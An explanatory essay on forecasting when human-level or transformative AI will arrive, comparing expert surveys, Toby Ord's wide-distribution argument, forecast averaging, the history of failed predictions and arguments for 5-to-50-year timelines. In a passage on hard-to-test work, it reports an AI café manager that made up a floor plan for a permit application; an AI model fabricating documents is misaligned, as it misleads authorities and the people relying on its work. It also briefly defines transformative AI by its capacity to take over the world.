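# Uncertain AI timelines and the case for preparing for economic disruption now

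## What is being forecast, and where AI stands at the end of 2026

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. The most discussed level is human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most or all cognitive work about as well as people. Such a system, if it cost less than a salary, could compete with workers across much of the economy, so its date matters to anyone who sets taxes, runs a pension fund or plans a school system. Forecasters disagree about the date by decades. Some think human-level AI is about a year away, while others think five years and fifty years are both unlikely. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines*, an essay for the research group Forethought, that the evidence cannot support any narrow range of dates.

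This leaves open how widely a reasonable person should spread their estimate of the date, and whether that spread is a reason to start economic preparations now or to wait until more is known. An answer to one question does not settle the other. Someone can be deeply unsure of the date and still think early preparation wasteful. Because preparations are slow, even someone who expects a long delay may want to start at once.

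### Three dates

Some forecasts seem to disagree only because they are about different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organization RAND, separates three stages. Capability begins when a system that can do the work first exists, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when people use the system widely in products and workflows. Societal transformation starts when AI measurably changes things like productivity and labor markets. For economic planning, the relevant changes are in jobs, wages and output.

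Suppose a laboratory has a model that can keep a mid-sized firm's accounts. Some years later, most firms have bought it, connected it to their banks and payrolls, and satisfied their auditors. The number of bookkeepers may fall later still, since many firms would rather leave vacancies unfilled than dismiss people. A newspaper could call any of these three moments the date when AI replaced bookkeepers.

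AI researchers mostly forecast capability, while economists mostly forecast economic change. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labor until 2045 may therefore both be right. The diffusion lag is the time between AI becoming able to do a kind of work and the economy changing as a result, and its length is also disputed. Sarma and colleagues think labor and education policy can respond to signs of economic change, which gives policymakers more time to watch and adjust than responding when a capability first appears. This works only if the policies take effect faster than the economy changes.

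### What counts as human-level

Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of AGI or something close to it. They differ in how much work the AI must do, whom it must match, and whether physical work counts. OpenAI's charter requires AI that can do most economically valuable work. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) is based on a 2019 survey that gave machine learning researchers a more exact definition: machines that collectively do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The tasks came from O\*NET, a database of American occupations. Other forecasters define the milestone as AI that matches the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task, or as the point where AI takes over AI research.

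Transformative AI is a different forecasting target because it is defined by its consequences. Ord uses the term for AI capable enough to change the world dramatically. His examples in the Forethought essay include making half of all people permanently unemployable and doubling the global rate of technological progress. The same person can therefore forecast a later date for transformative AI than for AGI without contradiction.

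None of these thresholds is sharp. Ord compares them to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan for the cloud, but once they are inside it, they can't say exactly when they entered. The comparison is a fair defense of using vague terms for long-range planning, but it also explains why the terms become less useful as AI approaches the thresholds.

### A forecast is a spread of chances

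A single year is a poor way to state a forecast, whatever the target. Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2026 divides 100 percentage points of probability among the periods when human-level AI might arrive. The numbers are invented.

| Arrival | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2029 | 10% | 10% |
| 2030–2034 | 25% | 35% |
| 2035–2039 | 15% | 50% |
| 2040–2049 | 20% | 70% |
| 2050–2069 | 20% | 90% |
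| 2070 or later, or never | 10% | 100% |

The median date is the end of 2039, because the forecaster thinks AI is 50% likely to arrive by then. The 80% interval runs from the end of 2029 to the end of 2069. The two tails outside it are a 10% chance of arrival within three years and a 10% chance of arrival after 2069 or not at all. The most likely years are the early 2030s, at 5% a year, but the forecaster still thinks arrival by the end of 2034 is unlikely. Real forecasts often have this lopsided shape, because AI cannot arrive before today but can arrive very late. Ord's own 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred.

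Anyone who hears only "2039" will probably picture a few years on either side. This forecaster gives the whole decade from 2035 to 2044 a chance of just 25%, if the chances within each period fall evenly across its years. The difference matters for planning. Take a retraining system that needs ten years to build, with work starting now. Going by the median, it will be ready with three years to spare. Going by the whole table, there is a 41% chance that human-level AI exists before the system does. (The economic effects would come later, by however long the diffusion lag turns out to be.)

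### How wording moves the answer

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. In the fall of 2023, each respondent gave three pairs of numbers for each milestone: a year and the probability that the milestone would be reached by then. The team fitted a curve to each respondent's three points and averaged the curves. The median date is the year in which the average curve crosses 50%.

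They asked about human-level performance in two ways. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." "Full automation of labor" arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, they told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work where being human is inherently an advantage, such as jury service.

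Respondents' median forecast was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labor, 69 years later. The two dates should nearly coincide, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and machines that beat people at every task ought to beat them at every occupation. The forecasts were much closer at the early end, where respondents gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and of full automation by 2037.

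Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they offer several possible explanations. Only the question about tasks asked people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about full automation, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, which may have brought the obstacles to mind. Some may have counted physical work under "occupations" but forgotten it under "tasks." Others may have answered about adoption, which the question expressly excludes. Sarma and colleagues, in a text that language models drafted and people checked, make the same mistake when they describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. In one passage they also pair the gap with an older survey's definition, which requires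 AI to do most professions as well as a typical person, a much lower standard than doing every task.

Chance probably doesn't explain why researchers expect full automation of labor so much later than high-level machine intelligence, because the gap recurs across surveys. Researchers who answered the 2016 survey, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), put full automation of labor 122 years away, again far later than high-level machine intelligence. In 2022 the medians were 2060 for high-level machine intelligence and 2164 for full automation.

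A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. In 2023, half the respondents received fixed probabilities and supplied the years, while the other half received fixed years and supplied the probabilities. The median forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away among those who supplied years and 34 years away among those who supplied probabilities. The published date of 2047 gives the two groups equal weight, and nobody knows which is more accurate.

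So it would be a mistake to quote 2047 as the date the profession expects. Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and they are experts in AI with no known skill at forecasting. The survey is also three years old, and AI has already reached some of its milestones earlier than respondents predicted. The survey is better evidence of how expectations are changing, because the wording stayed the same from year to year. Between 2022 and 2023, the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, and the median date for full automation moved 48 years earlier.

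### What AI can do in December 2026

The survey's respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, but it took three. In November 2026 AI systems proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture, and a computer verified the proof, although people still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). The evaluation nonprofit METR tracks progress in software work with a "50% time horizon," which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) explains as the time people need for software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November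 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. However, Fithian found the tenfold jump from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer use, at roughly 40 minutes a task.

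The same systems do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful; the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI, a group that studies AI trends, tried leading models on its own staff's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) gave the two best models an average of 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capability, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Epoch is only one research organization, and a claims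 office might see better or worse results, but Epoch's tasks are closer to a job than most benchmarks are.

### Whether the threshold is already behind us

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "I do think we're there." Neither gave a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, and the field has no generally accepted test. Even results on a single benchmark can be inconclusive. On ARC-AGI-3, which requires a system to work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests.

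Others think AGI arrived much earlier. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that it came with language models, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. He treats generality and skill as separate, so the first large language models could be general while barely articulate, just as a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Joscha Bach, who helped pioneer AGI research, disagrees because he thinks a truly intelligent system would need far less data and computing power to learn equally well.

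Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, takes a position between these that is easier to apply. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Anthropic's newest model "almost" AGI, which he defines as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. When he told the model to launch a business, it screened 22 ideas and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to build an early-notice service for equipment sales representatives. He would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students. When he asked for a website recreating a famous literature course, the first version was accurate but joyless, and he had to tell the model so. His definition excludes physical work and dealing with people, so, as he says, it leaves out most actual jobs.

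The threshold is close under Mollick's definition but much further off under the 2023 survey's, because "every task" includes wiring a new house, which respondents put 17 years away. If Huang and Brockman are right, only the capability date has passed. In *The Overhang*, Mollick (2026) thinks that September's models could already transform large sections of the economy, but that human institutions are too slow to keep up with them. If so, the dates that matter most for wages and public budgets are still ahead, and they depend on firms and governments as much as on laboratories.

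## The view that the date is uncertain over decades

In his March 2026 Forethought essay, Ord forecasts when transformative AI will arrive. He loosely defines it as AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with humanity's, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years, and he sees about a one in five chance of arrival within five years.

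Job loss isn't part of that definition, although Ord lists mass unemployment among his examples of dramatic change. A commenter on the Forethought essay at LessWrong, an online forum, objected that these thresholds could arrive years apart and in an uncertain order, so each needs its own distribution. The objection is sound, and it matters to a finance ministry because jobs could disappear well before 2038 or well after. Ord thinks unemployment could already be above 10% by 2035 if transformative AI arrives that year. He chose his threshold because most plans need to produce results before the world changes that much.

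### Two reasons for a wide range

Ord's first argument starts from the disagreement among forecasters. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. A month later he said that systems equivalent to a country of geniuses would arrive "almost certainly no later than 2030." Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, gives a median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. These forecasts are about somewhat different capabilities, but not different enough to explain the gap between the dates.

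Both camps take the evidence into account. Ord cites Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, who noticed that "long" timelines used to mean no sign of AGI for at least 30 years, whereas many people who hold them now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years. Expected timelines have become much shorter, but the two camps still disagree.

If you are sure AI will arrive before 2031, you have to believe that the informed people who expect it in 2045 are very unlikely to see the matter more clearly than you do. But if they are your equals in knowledge and judgment, they will see it more clearly about half the time. Ord adds that the forecasters come from different fields, with different evidence and rules of thumb, and that no individual is well placed to judge all of it.

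His second argument is that many forecasters, including those known for early dates, have wide distributions themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress that many readers took as a prediction of the year. Ord reports that in early 2026, Kokotajlo considered 2028 the most likely single year for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Yet he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

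Ord splits the same forecast by American presidential term, giving 28% to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to everything later. The next term is the most likely, but a government that planned only for it would be wrong about two times in three.

Other forecasts have a similar shape. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra each gave a probability distribution for when AI will be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but the distributions overlapped a good deal, and Ord thinks a simple mixture of the three would be a respectable forecast. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast later, and Erdil has moved his earlier. Also in 2023, Epoch AI collected leading estimates of when transformative AI will arrive, and every one had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide. Amodei's "almost certainly" is an exception,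 so this argument covers many forecasters but not all.

The two arguments are in slight tension, because if Kokotajlo and Erdil both hold wide, overlapping distributions, they disagree less than their medians suggest. Ord accepts this. People worried about AI tend to say it could transform the world within a few years, while cautious people say 10 to 20 years is more likely, and both statements are true on his own distribution. He thinks a substantial part of the public disagreement is between compatible claims like these.

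For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) regularly ask AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry for probabilistic forecasts about AI. Each expert's own uncertainty accounted for roughly half of the total variation in the forecasts, and disagreement between experts accounted for the other half.

A standard identity in statistics shows what follows if the same split holds for dates. When several forecasts get equal weight,

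pooled variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means.

If the two terms on the right are equal, the pooled variance is twice that of a typical expert, and the pooled standard deviation is √2, or about 1.4, times as large. An official who consults one expert will then hear a range about 30% too narrow, even if the expert is honest about being unsure. The equal split is an average over all the panel's questions, however, and could be different for the arrival of AGI.

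In April and May 2026, the panel forecast when AGI would arrive, using a demanding definition. The AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labor. Panelists forecast the year when most of them would agree that such a system exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 80% gives overall chances of very roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. This forecast is later than Ord's, though its target is arguably easier, and it is also wide.

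### How averaging works

Ord's first argument amounts to a rule for combining forecasts: give each credible person some weight and average the probabilities. Take two forecasters whom you trust equally. One gives an 80% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2031 and the other gives 10%. The average is

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10% = 45%.

Both are fairly confident, but in opposite directions, and the 45% figure comes from not knowing which of them to believe.

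The weights need not be equal. If you trust the first forecaster three times as much as the second, the answer is 62.5%. To bring it below 20%, you would have to give the first forecaster less than one-seventh of the weight, which is hard to defend if you regard them as well informed. Some statisticians prefer to average odds instead of probabilities. The odds here are 4 to 1 and 1 to 9, and their geometric mean is 2 to 3, or a 40% chance. How you average the two forecasts matters much less than whether you count both.

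Averaging the forecasters' dates would be a mistake. If one forecaster is nearly sure of 2029 and the other of 2049, the midpoint is 2039, which both consider very unlikely. Averaging their probabilities instead gives a distribution with peaks at 2029 and 2049, and a government would have to plan for both.

An averaged forecast also changes as time passes. Suppose the first forecaster had put 40% on arrival by the end of 2028 and the second 3%, and 2028 ends without human-level AI. The first forecaster gave this outcome a 60% chance and the second 97%, so the weight on the first falls from 50% to 60/(60 + 97), or about 38%. Both must also revise their own numbers, because part of the forecast period has passed without arrival. The averaged chance of arrival by the end of 2031 drops from 45% to about 30%. This is still far above the second forecaster's original 10%, because the first forecaster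 already thought it fairly likely that human-level AI would not arrive by the end of 2028, so its absence is only weak evidence against that forecast.

### The record of past forecasts

People have forecast human-level AI for more than 60 years, and the most famous failed forecast may be partly invented. In the *Life* magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Darrach wrote that other researchers thought this was a little wishful, and that many asked for 15 years.

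Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original sources for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, found that Minsky protested the quotation at the time and later called it made up. Darrach's article is careless in other ways, misspelling the name of the robot it describes, Shakey, and calling Alan Turing "Ronald." Minsky later said that he had shared the view of his colleague John McCarthy, who expected an intelligent system in "four to four hundred years." If so, Minsky held a wider range than Ord's early on, but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of him endorsing it is from 1981.

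Better-documented forecasts from the period were also too early. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would take over the most difficult problems of science around 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for a machine far beyond any human intellect to about 1994, give or take ten years. Researchers as a group were more cautious. In a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level computing within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later still. The poll apparently did not record how confident they were.

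Muehlhauser thinks the field learned from this embarrassment, and that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. When progress sped up, forecasters often predicted milestones too late. Machine learning researchers surveyed in 2022 thought AI would not write simple Python code until around 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest. In a forecasting tournament the same year, superforecasters, who have outstanding records on political and economic questions, gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025, as the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported.

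Between these two periods, in 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to 549 people in four groups and received 170 replies. They reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The survey asked when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were a 10% chance by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075.

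It is too early to judge this forecast. The first of its three dates has passed, but respondents gave only a 10% chance by then, so a miss is weak evidence against the forecast. The spread of the answers is more informative. Respondents' mean year for a 50% chance was 2081, four decades after the median, because a minority gave dates centuries away. For a 90% chance, 28 people answered "never." The people who replied were also unrepresentative, since 65% of those invited from two conferences about AGI answered, against 29% of the most-cited AI researchers and 10% of a Greek professional association. The conference group's median was 2040, and the most-cited researchers' was 2050. Müller and Bostrom noted that forecasts of AI tend to land about 25 years ahead, whenever they are made, and their own survey's forecast was 27 years ahead.

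In 2020, the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, was about 50 years away. It then fell to about five years away. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers organization 80,000 Hours, says this took four years, and Ord says five. Either way, the expected wait fell by about 45 years, far more than the time that had passed.

Such a long slide in one direction should worry anyone who relies on the estimate. A forecaster who expects to choose an earlier date next year ought to choose it today, so good forecasts should move later about as often as they move earlier. The slide suggests that language models were an enormous surprise or that the community was slow to respond to the evidence, and probably both. More recent revisions look better because they have gone in both directions. Around the start of 2025, Metaculus' *When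 will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) showed a median of April 2030. By February 2026 the median had moved later, to 2033, and later that year it was November 2030, with half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036. These revisions of two or three years are small compared with that range, which spans more than eight years.

80,000 Hours points out flaws in the Metaculus definition of AGI. It requires general robotic abilities but not the ability to carry out long projects or come up with new scientific ideas, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

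Forecasters have been wrong in both directions, so widening the range of dates is a better correction than adding or subtracting ten years. Most of the recent errors concern particular tests, and when an AI passes a test early, we still don't know how many more abilities it needs before it transforms an economy. A forecaster who was badly wrong about the Olympiad could still be roughly right in expecting that transformation around 2050.

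### When some forecasters know more

Forecasters differ in knowledge, track record and incentives, which weakens the case for averaging their forecasts. The leaders of AI companies have seen models that the public has not, and 80,000 Hours judges that they have been among the most accurate about recent progress, although too optimistic. But they also raise money on the promise of rapid progress, and people who doubt that AGI is near seldom run companies that are trying to build it. Superforecasters have better track records on short-range questions and less to gain from a particular answer, but *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, an analysis of the 2022 tournament, finds only limited evidence that their accuracy carries over to AI or to distant dates.

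People with the same evidence still disagree about timelines, which suggests that private evidence is not the main cause of disagreement. Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then colleagues at Epoch AI, debated when AI would drive substantial economic growth. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, whose poster had not heard the recording and could not vouch for the details, Erdil expected this to take 30 to 35 years or more and Barnett 10 to 15. Both knew the same trends in computing power and test scores. They disagreed about how to interpret AI's uneven abilities, and especially about whether acting independently over a long period is a much harder problem than the specialized skills AI has already mastered. Seeing a laboratory's private evidence might settle part of that question, but probably not how quickly the wider economy would respond.

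Expert opinion has also been unstable. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) reports that many experts had come to expect AGI later than they had a year before, then reversed course within months. One of them, the programmer Andrej Karpathy, dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and two months later called them "alien tools" that were disrupting his profession. It is reasonable to change a forecast quickly when the facts change, but confidence in a narrow range is hard to justify if a few months of new models can shift it by years.

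Weighting forecasts equally is still only a starting point. Many forecasters read one another's work, so 1,900 people on Metaculus do not hold 1,900 independent opinions, and a careful model by two people may deserve more weight than a large crowd's impressions. Better evidence can also justify a narrower range. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo works, reported slightly earlier dates and somewhat greater confidence after the group improved its model and data. People who cannot identify the best forecaster can use the disagreement among forecasters to judge how uncertain to be, but the best forecaster, if there is one, has much less reason to defer to the others.

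### Whether 3 to 100 years is a forecast at all

Ord's range is wide, and he thinks "no idea when it will happen" would summarize his view better than any single year, though it leaves out some of what he knows. Dividing his probabilities by the number of years they cover shows what that summary omits.

| Period, counting from March 2026 | Chance of arrival | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| First 3 years, to 2029 | 10% | 3.3% |
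| Next 2 years, to 2031 | 10% | 5% |
| Next 7 years, to 2038 | 30% | 4.3% |
| Next 88 years, to 2126 | 40% | 0.5% |
| Later or never | 10% | n/a |

Ord's interval is wide because its late end is so far away, but half of the probability falls in the first 12 years, and a typical year in the early 2030s is about ten times as likely as a typical year after 2038. For a government deciding what to build this decade, most of the useful information is in the early end, which is fairly specific. Ord's numbers contradict both Amodei, who almost ruled out anything after 2030, and anyone who is sure that nothing will happen before mid-century. Ord warns ministers against picking whichever date in the range suits them or treating the uncertainty as a reason to wait.

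No single outcome could prove such a wide forecast wrong, since it allows for arrival in either 2029 or 2080. It can still do worse than a rival forecast. If transformative AI arrives in 2032, a forecaster who gave that year 15% will have done more than three times as well as Ord, who gave it about 4%. If it doesn't arrive that year, that forecaster will have done worse than Ord. People who publish wide distributions give up the chance of being strikingly right to avoid being badly wrong, which is sensible for a public budget and perhaps unwise for an investor.

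In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin 2026), an interview recorded on July 2, 2026, and published in August, Ord gave the same median as before and much the same interval. He could not rule out transformative AI within nine months but thought it unlikely. He argued that companies cannot keep multiplying their spending on computing power at the recent rate. He also said that the largest recent gains came in mathematics and coding, where a model can attempt a problem repeatedly and check each answer, which it cannot do when learning to run a café at a profit.

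He gave that interview before the results of the fall, so we can't tell from it how he would respond to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. By his reasoning, the proof should move his date only somewhat, because a computer can check a proof. The proof is more relevant to his requirement that AI double the rate of scientific progress. AI may already have done that in mathematics, but mathematics is a small part of science and technology, and most of the rest depends on experiments, factories and clinical trials. Success at work that nobody can check automatically, such as the staff tasks on which models still fall short of Epoch AI's standard, would be stronger evidence for an earlier date.

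## The view that five years and fifty years are both unlikely

Many people who doubt that human-level AI is imminent also doubt that it is generations away. They think it will probably arrive between about 5 and 50 years from now, and their median estimate is often 10 to 20 years away. Ord's forecast fits this view, with a median 12 years away when he made it. So does a much narrower forecast from someone nearly certain that human-level AI will arrive in the 2030s or 2040s. Both forecasters could truthfully call five years and fifty years unlikely, but they would give a planner very different advice.

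### Who holds the view, and who has moved

Erdil has made the most detailed case for this view. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) explains his median of 2045, then 20 years away, and also gives a 30% chance of arrival within 10 years. His median had been 40 years away in *AI Timelines*, a 2023 exchange with Cotra and Kokotajlo, compared with 13 years for Cotra and 4 for Kokotajlo.

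In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, its host, Dwarkesh Patel, gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar work by 2032. He gave the same odds that AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028. The 2032 date was seven years away when he chose it and is now five or six years away, so anyone who still holds that forecast can hardly call such AI unlikely within five years.

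Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that working AI agents were about a decade away. By an agent he meant something like an employee or an intern (Willison, 2025). He thought his timeline was five to ten times more pessimistic than many public predictions (Fortune, 2025). Two months later he reversed his opinion of coding agents, and in May 2026 he joined the team that trains Anthropic's base models (Axios, *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*, 2026). He is no longer a good example of someone who expects slow progress over the next decade, though neither event amounts to a new date for AGI.

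*How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (FutureSearch, 2026) found that every prominent forecaster it tracked who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 also chose an earlier date. In October, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, cut his estimate of the time until AGI from 3–5 years to 2–3 years (Hunt, 2026, *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*). The blogger Scott Alexander still has a median in the middle range. In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten), he estimates the chance that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

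### Why it might take more than five years

Patel doubts an early date mainly because language models don't improve with practice as employees do. He compares using a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing better instructions for the next one. No instructions could produce a saxophonist this way, but users have no other way to teach a model. Patel had spent over a hundred hours trying to make models useful for his podcast, and he still hired people because models didn't retain what they had learned about his taste after a session ended.

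Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, replied that people learn on the job mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which AI training can imitate. Models are worse at judging their own work and need more examples, but he thinks these are differences of degree and are shrinking. Patel still disagreed in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, pointing out that laboratories were paying for practice environments to teach models to use a web browser or Excel. He thinks this makes no sense if a humanlike learner is close. Wiblin observes that coding agents became useful at the end of 2025 without any visible progress on learning from experience, which weakens Patel's case somewhat.

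Reliability may explain that jump. Suppose a job has 100 steps and one error ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 37% of such jobs, and at 99.9% it will finish 90%. Agents can therefore seem hopeless for years and then become useful within months, so people should be cautious about ruling out an early date because today's agents fail. But not all failures are random. According to Wiblin, METR's rule of thumb is that a model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given difficulty always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. Repeated attempts help only with the middle third, and an employer who dismissed the staff would have no one to do the tasks the model never completes.

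Work that is hard to test may hold AI back for longer. An AI manager called Mona runs a café in Stockholm, where it hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and usually ordered the coffee. It also made up a floor plan for a permit application and bought 120 eggs, though the café has no way to cook them. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. On AA-Briefcase, a test that sets a month of messy office work, the best model completed everything required in about 3% of tasks. Wiblin, who described the café and the test in July 2026, thinks models have gone "from catastrophic failure to mere failure" at such work, but nobody has measured whether their performance at it is catching up with their coding.

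Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will be able to do half of a class of programming tasks that would take people years or decades, provided the results are easy to check. But it puts the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 at slightly under 30%, which is nearly double the author's previous estimate.

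### Why it might take less than fifty

A fifty-year wait would require progress to stall soon and stay slow for decades, and so far it hasn't stalled. Wiblin reports that Epoch AI's general index of AI capability rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024, and two to three times faster after that. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) used workers' judgments of how well AI did tasks from their jobs. In mid-2024, models succeeded at roughly 60% of text-based tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, and by late 2025 at over 70%. If these trends continue, models will succeed at most text-based tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. Success required only "minimally sufficient" quality, which many employers would reject, but these results show no sign of a decades-long stall.

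Erdil bases his own estimate on when AI revenue will reach about $20 trillion a year, which he estimates is what remote-capable jobs worldwide pay. He treats revenue of that size as a sign that AI has taken over the work. He extended the revenue growth of NVIDIA, the main supplier of AI chips, and got a date seven or eight years away. But he expected growth to slow, because internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation. On his preferred curve, the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

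Erdil's method can also be applied to more recent figures. In July 2026 Wiblin expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to exceed $200 billion by December. Reaching $20 trillion from there would take a 100-fold increase, or 6.6 doublings. If the next doubling takes a year and growth never slows, that would take 6.6 years. With Erdil's slowdown it would take about 23 years, close to his original answer. But in the first half of 2026 the companies' combined revenue grew at an eightfold annual rate, doubling every four months. Starting from that pace, they would need less than eight years even with the slowdown. Six months of growth is a weak basis for any forecast, and revenue is only a rough measure of how much work AI does. Still, if Erdil's method now yields dates in the mid-2030s, his median of 2045 needs more support from his other arguments.

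Erdil bases one of those arguments on computing power, assuming that AI will at first need about as much computation as the human brains it replaces. At the end of 2024, all of NVIDIA's data center chips had less than a thousandth of the computing power he attributes to humanity's brains. If prices keep falling at the present rate, spending $10 trillion a year could buy about ten times the brains' total in 20 years. This gives him a reason to expect AI to arrive in the middle range specifically, which most arguments against early or late dates do not provide.

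### What happens if spending slows

Rapid growth in computing power makes an early date plausible, but it can't last. In July 2026 Wiblin cited an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, or slightly more than triples each year. The number of machines that print advanced chips grows by only about 20% a year. AI companies partly fill the gap by taking chips and memory that would otherwise go into phones, computers and game consoles, and by 2030 they are on course to absorb a huge share of world production. Patel expects growth in the computing power used for training to end this decade for similar reasons. Progress must then come mostly from better algorithms, so he concludes that the yearly chance of AGI "craters."

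Spending could slow sooner. Wiblin puts investment in AI infrastructure at about $600 billion in 2026 and estimates that the new data centers must bring in about that much revenue each year to give investors a good return. If revenue falls short, or if investors lose confidence and money becomes expensive to raise, companies will order fewer chips.

As a simple model, suppose each doubling of computing power has a 3% chance of producing human-level AI, an invented figure. While computing power triples every year, the chance of arrival is 4.7% a year, or 21% over five years. Then suppose spending stops growing after five years. If the price of computing power keeps falling by about 30% a year, as it did over the past decade, a constant budget will still buy about 43% more each year, and the yearly chance drops to 1.6%. In this model, the chance that human-level AI arrives is 21% in the first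 five years, 40% in the next 45 and 39% after that.

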